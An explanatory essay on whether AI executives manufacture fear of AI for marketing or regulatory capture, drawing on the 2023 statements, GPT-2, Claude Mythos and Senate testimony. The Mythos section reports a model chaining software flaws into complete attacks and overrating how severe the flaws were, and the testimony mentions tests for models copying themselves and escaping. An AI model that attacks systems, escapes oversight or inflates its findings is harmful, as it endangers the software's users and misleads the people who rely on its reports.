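# Do AI leaders manufacture fear of AI? Public cynicism, industry motives and the news media

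## What is claimed about AI leaders, fear and the media

For more than a decade, people in and around the artificial intelligence industry have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some of them now run frontier companies, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. Many people suspect that industry figures such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates spread fear of AI through the news media because they gain from it.

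Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, so AI companies' warnings about their own products arouse suspicion. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings against smoking, and chose to respond by calling for more research. AI companies, on Kayser-Bril's account, do the reverse and talk up future risks. In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick paper warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

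A common reply is that the warnings are marketing, because a machine that could end the world sounds powerful enough to buy, or at least to invest in. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. So does *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, which cites among other things two models that their makers held back as too dangerous to release. Even Altman accused a rival of "fear-based marketing", or presenting a product as dangerous to make it look powerful, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. OpenAI soon restricted a similar tool of its own, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*.

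On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. As UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported, Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81.3 billion. A cynic may see the announcement as a message to new shareholders about how powerful the product is, while someone more trusting may see a company delaying what those shareholders paid for.

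### Hype and existential risk

In this dispute, "AI hype" means claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence and draw attention or money. "Existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The risk that machines permanently hold power over surviving humans would count.

Warnings about a technology can also be hype. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into dangers. Hype can also be sincere, because a person can believe an inflated claim and still profit from it. Whether a particular claim about existential risk is hype therefore depends mainly on the evidence for the risk, and only partly on who is making the claim.

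### The two statements of 2023

Arguments about the leaders' motives rely heavily on two short documents from the spring of 2023. The earlier is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank set up in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Its reasons ranged from machine-made propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It does not use the word "extinction". It also says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which counts against reading the letter as an industry production.

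More than 27,000 people had signed the open letter by early May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatories. The best-known were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers, but not Gates or the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), Musk did not help to write the letter. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. In the same document, the institute responded to the charge that the letter feeds hype by saying that it assumed AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many expected, but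 that it might be wrong.

The later document, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at its release, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Gates, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Bengio had shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. LeCun, then at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that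 no leader of Meta had, and it also called for action on the harm AI already does.

The two lists of signatories differ. Musk is among the leading signatories of the pause letter but not of the extinction statement, and the reverse is true of Gates. The chief executives of the frontier companies did not sign the pause letter, which asked their companies to stop doing something, but they did sign the extinction statement, which asked nothing of anyone in particular. A cynic could conclude that they were willing to sign only what required nothing of them. The Future of Life Institute guessed, more charitably, that the labs would have liked a pause but feared what competitors would do in the meantime.

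### Who makes the claim

The manufactured-fear claim is that industry leaders, for their own gain, spread fear of AI that they exaggerate or do not feel. People who agree on little else make versions of it. On the left, Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are announcing that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. Among investors, the leading voice is David Sacks, who also advises President Trump on technology. In September 2026 Sacks told Altman and Amodei that if they really wanted to slow down, they could do so without asking Washington. If they did not, he wrote, their warnings would prove to be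 "just another bid for regulatory capture" (the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain) or an election-season "psyop". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks as overblown. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and accused Amodei of "pretending", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Vice President JD Vance found it a "bit weird" that companies were begging for regulation, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that the notion of a manufactured panic was already spreading among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley.

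These critics contradict one another about what regulation would do to the AI companies. Sacks suspects that the companies want it because it would protect them. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

### Four claims in one

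Such contradictions arise because the manufactured-fear claim combines four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The origin claim is that the industry invented the fear. The sincerity claim is that its leaders do not believe what they say. The benefit claim is that they profit from saying it. The channel claim is that the media carry the message because the industry sets the agenda.

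If the origin claim is true, there should be few serious warnings from before the companies had anything to sell. People with a stake in the companies should also be more alarmed than academics or former staff. The magazine Prospect, though dismissive of talk of extinction, traces the fear back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. A better test than fiction is when people began to argue seriously that this might happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. Disproving the origin claim would still leave Prospect's more modest charge, which is harder to refute, that the industry has capitalised on stories that already existed.

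If AI leaders do not believe their warnings, as the sincerity claim holds, they should give lower odds of disaster to colleagues in private than to reporters, and go quiet when a warning threatens their interests. They should also avoid costly signals, which show sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports a blunter test from Sacks, who says it makes no sense for Amodei to run a frontier company while believing that frontier AI will end humanity. Amodei has argued, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* summarizes it, that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. A frightened person who accepted that argument would go on building, just as a cynic would, so Sacks's test separates the sincere from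 the insincere less well than it seems to.

Testimony from people inside AI companies is more useful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy. Yet he treats Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning of exactly that, as a credible witness to what people at the company think. Such testimony may not reveal exaggeration, which the manufactured-fear claim also covers. A leader might, for example, privately put the danger at 2 percent but talk in public as if it were 20 percent.

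Supporters of the benefit claim have different benefits in mind. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three and rejects them all. The first is advertising, and if it works, we would expect money and customers to follow the warnings. The second is distraction, the argument that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI does now. If so, we would expect reporters and regulators to neglect matters such as copyright and water use. The third, which Alexander thinks is the most popular, is regulatory capture, which would produce rules that a rich company can bear but a small one cannot.

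To judge whether the companies benefited in each case, we have to compare how they did with how they would have done had they stayed silent. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while its chief executive was warning of mass job losses, but investors might have paid as much for a company that never mentioned danger. The comparison should also include losses, such as the worldwide fall in AI-related shares on 14 September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development. Even if the companies did benefit, that wouldn't show that they gave the warnings for that reason. Despite the talk of a sales pitch, Seymour does not doubt that the insiders who give these warnings believe them.

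If the channel claim is true, coverage of AI risk should rise when companies make announcements and should rely on invested sources, people quoted in a news story who are developing or selling the AI product under discussion. Reporters should also repeat the industry's figures without asking where they come from. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes this last complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, saying that journalists "parrot the round numbers". Coverage that follows accidents, court cases or politicians, or that relies mainly on outsiders, would count against the claim. On the right, the claim takes another form. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, points to philanthropic money from an early backer of Anthropic that helps pay for AI journalism. Counting who gets quoted in the news would not detect such influence through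 funding.

As defined, the manufactured-fear claim is true only if the sincerity claim holds, at least in its weaker form that AI leaders exaggerate, and if gain is their reason for speaking. Proof that their companies profit would not be enough to establish that motive. The origin claim need not be true, since a company can exaggerate a fear that somebody else started. The channel claim mostly concerns how widely the fear spreads.

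### Motive and truth

None of the four claims settles whether AI is dangerous. A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain, as when a locksmith warns of burglars. People can also be sincere and mistaken, as Marcus thinks the insiders are about extinction by 2030.

People who deny the danger can also be accused of having a financial motive. Trump's financial disclosures show that he has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on. LeCun, who says he is not worried, now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit most of the prominent people on both sides.

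Motive matters when the public has to take someone's word. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that frontier companies work with unreleased models for weeks before anyone else sees them. The companies therefore often warn about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe. Listeners have good reason to discount such a warning if the speaker gains from it, but they should discount it less when outsiders can examine the model.

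## The case that the warnings are a sales pitch

People who call the warnings a sales pitch point to how a warning helps the company that gives it, and rarely claim to know what Altman or Amodei privately believes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that most signatories of the statement on extinction, including some of his friends, were genuinely worried. But it bothered him that the people who build AI and profit from it were leading the call to fear it. He could see how that would help them, since "doomsaying is great marketing".

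### Danger as an advertisement

Calling a product a threat to humanity makes it seem important without sounding like a boast. Calo reasons that businesses and schools then worry about falling behind, and politicians worry that China will develop the technology first. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

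Bourne (2023) argues in *AI Hype* that public relations professionals act as cheerleaders for AI and are deeply implicated in the hype around it. She also argues that end-of-the-world scenarios are the latest phase of this hype, which would mean that the same profession promotes both AI's promises and its threats.

The argument works at least as well for lesser dangers. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which an employer could read as a promise of lower payroll costs. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks such forecasts went beyond the evidence. In a piece carried by The Straits Times, she cites a survey of 6,000 American and European executives in which 90 percent of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment in the previous three years. The survey suggests that most employers had not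 yet seen the kind of job losses Amodei described, though it cannot refute a forecast about the next five years.

The companies' best answer is that the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the hacking skills that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for repairing software. An honest description of such a model will advertise it, whether or not anyone intends that. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the wording of a warning why the company gave it, and they have to test whether the model can do what the company says.

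### Candour and temptation

Olson's own explanation is that admitting a fault makes a speaker more believable. She cites studies since the 1940s which found that people argue more persuasively when they concede the weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. She says Altman has long understood this. In his twenties he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product, and as head of OpenAI he told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

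This explains why candour might benefit a speaker, but an honest speaker would benefit as much as a calculating one. Olson herself acknowledges that nobody without access to Anthropic's Mythos model could easily judge how far the company's warnings about it were scaremongering.

A warning may also make a product more tempting. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack set two theories against each other, using labels on violent television programmes. On the "tainted fruit" theory, a warning puts viewers off by implying that the programme is harmful. On the "forbidden fruit" theory, it attracts them, because people resent a threat to their freedom to watch. Wren, in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, summarizes the three experiments:

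- Bushman and Stack first found that warning labels raised interest in violent programmes, above all when the warning came from the US Surgeon General.
- They then measured how strongly each person resisted being told what to do. Labelled violent programmes especially attracted the people who scored high.
- Finally they compared a label that merely informed viewers that a film contained some violence with one that also advised "viewer discretion". The warning raised interest more than the information did.

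*Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) cites a later overview that reported the same attraction among children and teenagers aged 8 to 17, and a possible reverse effect in younger children.

The experiments fit some AI warnings better than others. A warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't stop anyone from opening ChatGPT, so it threatens no freedom and gives listeners little to resist. A model that most customers cannot have is much closer to forbidden fruit. Even then the comparison is loose, because the Surgeon General was not selling a television programme, and a company's security department doesn't choose software the way a person chooses a film.

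### The only safe pair of hands

*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) places the warnings in an old tradition of selling computers by fear. Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM to make competing machines, complained in the 1970s that IBM's salespeople instilled "fear, uncertainty and doubt" in customers who were considering his computers. In the 1990s the owners of DR-DOS, a rival to Microsoft's operating system, accused Microsoft of the same tactic. Internal memos showed Bill Gates and other executives admitting that DR-DOS was the better product, and Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million.

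IBM and Microsoft spread doubts about other people's products, but Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies spread fear of their own to show that only the inventor can be trusted to design the technology safely and even to regulate it. Altman has made a similar complaint about competitors. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

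Anthropic says publicly that no single organization can deal with the security problems its models raise, and that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Kherroubi Garcia's examples also vary in strength. One is the 2023 pause letter, which no AI company wrote. A warning about AI in general also frightens customers away from every seller, except perhaps the one with the most careful reputation. The argument therefore fits Anthropic, which markets itself as cautious, better than it fits OpenAI.

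### The tobacco comparison and the distraction argument

Only AI executives volunteer that their product might end civilization. Kayser-Bril argues that every other industry copied the cigarette makers' call for more research. As recently as March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. The nuclear industry has always played down its real risk of catastrophe.

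Kayser-Bril nevertheless thinks the purpose is the same, which is to escape regulation of the harm a product does now. A cigarette company had to cast doubt on the danger because its customers were already dying. An AI company can admit the danger of a catastrophe from machines nobody has built yet without driving customers away from its current product.

The contrast with tobacco can also support the AI companies. Tobacco executives earned their reputation by hiding what they knew, and an executive who thought a product was dangerous and wanted to behave better would say so. If both silence and warnings prove bad faith, a company could show good faith only by closing.

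According to the distraction argument, talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Calo's examples are errors, repeated prejudices, surveillance by governments and companies, displaced workers and heavy energy use. Correcting these faults takes staff and money, and Calo says the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for dismissing people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. He expects action against extinction to cost the companies far less, because it would consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He accepts that society could in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but money and attention are finite, and the statement on extinction itself called for "priority".

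Bender describes the companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Marx also considers environmental damage the greater threat.

Kayser-Bril points out that in early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were talking about discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information. Earlier official papers on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. By September 2023, after the two statements had come out, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the second one, and within seconds she was praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril sees a precedent in the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory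 when Musk promoted it in 2013. He says Musk used it to block a planned high-speed railway in California. He thinks the AI executives probably noticed that their story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting.

The order of events fits this account, but it does not show that the warnings changed von der Leyen's mind about the Act. Kayser-Bril also accuses executives of calling for a pause in 2023 and then ignoring it. That charge applies to Musk but not to the heads of the frontier companies, who never signed the call. The publisher of the extinction statement had also asked for action on existing harm. Researchers have since tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about such harm.

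### What the argument has to prove

The sales-pitch argument needs the benefit claim, one of the four claims that make up the manufactured-fear claim, because warnings are a pitch only if they bring in customers, investors, recruits or political favours. It also needs part of the channel claim, because warnings can't sell anything unless someone reports them. It does not need the origin claim.

Calo's version of the argument also doesn't depend on whether the companies are sincere, and neither does Newport's. Newport coined the phrase "doom trolling" after Anthropic published a report in June 2026 on AI that improves itself beyond human control. He argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich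 a few shareholders. Amodei answers that less careful competitors would carry on. This challenges only the first half of Newport's argument, which assumes that a company does more good by leaving the race than by staying in it.

Dropping the sincerity claim makes the argument easier to defend but leaves the motive unproved. To prove it, critics need cases in which a company claimed more danger than the evidence supported, and they mainly cite two.

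### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another, but declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the announcement's authors.

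Olson and others recall that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which urged the company to publish the model, attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage. Accusations of hype followed within weeks. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written by a former OpenAI intern who had been shocked by how well the model wrote, discussed them in March 2019. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the company's side, arguing that faking media had never been so easy.

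OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was 8 percent of the full model's size, and the May version was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A half-size version followed in August, and the full model came out about nine months after the first announcement. Meanwhile, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

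Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadism. But when OpenAI published the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also noted that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the half-size version already in circulation.

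Olson concludes that nothing happened except that people grew more curious about OpenAI. That is roughly right about the harm, and the replications suggest that the delay could not have held off a determined propagandist for long. But GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI feared, and the company had hedged its warning heavily. The warning was also hardly a sales pitch in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI eventually gave the model away. If the company gained anything, it was attention and perhaps recruits, since the announcement invited people to apply.

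The case also fits poorly with the argument that talk of the future distracts from ordinary, present-day harms, because fake news, impersonation and spam are harms of that kind.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its reason was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

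Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

Altman did not, and later that month he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was in fact giving participants up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge them. Altman said OpenAI would lean towards releasing its technology broadly.

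Before the end of April, Altman announced that OpenAI's own security tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to "critical cyber defenders", according to TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. He said OpenAI would work with the government and others to decide who should have access, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber launch to trusted cybersecurity professionals only*. OpenAI held back a version with fewer guardrails while the public could use ordinary GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic held back the whole model. Still, Altman had adopted a milder form of a precaution he had mocked. This could mean that he had come to see a real danger or that he had decided the marketing was worth copying.

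Outside tests support the claim of danger up to a point. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute, a British government body, also ran a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

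In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second attack, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

By early May, tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, calls the project "a fantastic PR move", and blames reporters for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. The British tests do not settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws, because they measured simulated attacks and not the search for unknown flaws in real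 software. Schneier also complains that Anthropic withheld the data needed to check its claims. That complaint is harder to answer, though Anthropic says that publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

On 22 May Anthropic reported that Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws but only 62.4 percent to be of high or critical severity.

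Months later, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws rated by both Claude and the people who maintain the software, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found totals that did not match, and recalled that when Mythos reported five flaws in the widely used program curl, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed one. He still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

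The model exaggerated the severity of perhaps four in ten of the flaws it rated serious, according to human reviewers. Anthropic's headline claim still holds, because at the reviewers' rate the open-source total would come to nearly 3,900 serious flaws. These figures show no sign that the company invented the danger.

The benefit of the restriction is less clear. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. After almost five months, Garrity counted 202 repairs of all kinds out of 26,153 findings. Both he and Anthropic blame the shortage of people to check and fix what the model finds. Large companies moved faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The short head start therefore helped organizations with big security staffs most.

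On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as a new version of Mythos but passes risky requests to a weaker one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it cost twice as much as the company's previous top models. A critic will point out that eighteen days earlier Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a release. Anthropic can reply that it had promised in April to release models of this class once it had the safeguards, and that it doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch.

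Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreigners from both models because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone. The company now played down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the government had seen only minor findings that other public models could match. After testing weaker models, it repeated this argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and also tightened its safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

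A cynic will notice that Anthropic stressed the danger when it controlled access and played it down when the government did. But if looking dangerous sold the product, an official order treating it as a national security threat would have been very good publicity. Anthropic instead spent those weeks arguing that what had alarmed the government was routine. At that point it had more to gain from getting its customers back than from raising alarm.

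## The case that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

The government order that shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 hurt Anthropic by stopping it from selling its own product. Other rules could help a leading AI company by burdening its competitors, and many opponents of AI regulation think the warnings are meant to bring about such rules. On their account, executives frighten politicians into passing rules that a large company can afford to follow but a start-up cannot. The rules would also hamper open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter.

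By September 2026 the suspicion that the warnings were a bid for favourable regulation was familiar enough that a PBS presenter raised it with the reporter Amrith Ramkumar, who said people like David Sacks often voice it.

### How a licence can protect the companies it restrains

Suppose a government, alarmed by talk of catastrophe, forbids anyone to release a powerful AI model without a licence. To get one, a developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and file reports, which costs, say, $10 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on the licence, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half. A developer who gives a model away would have no sales to cover the cost, and could not recall the model if the government withdrew the licence, because other people would already have copies.

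Investors notice this and put their money elsewhere, so fewer rivals appear and the licensed companies can charge more. The agency also needs staff who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies it licenses. It may well adopt the tests that those companies already run. Once the companies have paid to comply, they have a reason to defend the rule against anyone who wants to simplify it. This process is called regulatory capture, and it can happen without a bribe or a secret plan.

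A high cost does not prove capture. Large companies also find it easier to pay for drug trials, but that does not justify abolishing the trials. A better sign of capture is a rule that burdens small developers more than the danger of their models warrants. Legislators can spare small developers by requiring a licence only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Even then, a start-up that wants to overtake the leaders must eventually train a model above that threshold, and it will face the full cost just as it begins to compete with them.

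### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics often borrow a theory from the American economist Bruce Yandle, who joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalled that he arrived ready to teach regulators some economics and was surprised to find that industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some feared that he would succeed in abolishing the rules.

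Yandle explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle argued that businesses want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while the public believes the rule serves only the public interest. In a much older example he gave, London's weavers secured a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions.

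The weavers are a better analogy for AI companies than the bootleggers are. Bootleggers avoid the burden of a law by ignoring it, whereas a frontier company would have to obey a licensing rule and would gain only if compliance cost its rivals more.

Yandle's theory does not imply that the moral campaigners are wrong or that the profiteers invented their cause. Baptists, for example, did not get their objection to alcohol from bootleggers. The theory is also loose, and Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

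Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers generally win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

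Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Even if he is right, the banks did not start the demand for reform by warning that banking was dangerous. The example shows how companies can exploit a public fear after others have raised it.

A month later Andreessen said on a podcast sponsored by his own firm that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* that a spokesperson for the firm declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, a large company that published its own models for others to use.

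Andreessen suggests that people who receive salaries or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence and found that it led to Stanford researchers reporting many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs also objects that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although AI's success would make him much richer.

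Andreessen's firm, a16z, later applied the comparison to advocacy groups. It sees idealists in these groups working alongside opportunists who knowingly protect market share, and it gave this as its reason for building its own political programme. But if being paid to argue about regulation makes someone a bootlegger, the term also applies to the people who run that programme.

### Altman's Senate testimony

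People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture usually cite a Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities. He would also require independent audits and safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic".

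Altman gave other answers at the hearing that also fit the capture theory. Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would dominate AI. Altman replied that only a small number would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. When asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules he proposed, he offered to send recommendations. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

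But Altman also asked the senators to protect the competitors he supposedly wanted to shut out. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that licences should apply only above a threshold. He said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source developers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a regulatory agency, Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus, who was also testifying, named regulatory capture as another danger and said he fully agreed with Altman.

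People who cite the hearing as a plea to burden small rivals tend to leave out the exemption Altman proposed for small developers. Sceptics can fairly object that he risked nothing by proposing it, and that a start-up strong enough to threaten OpenAI would need a licence anyway. They can also point out that he said small developers would still have to comply with some rules, and that the threshold could move up or down.

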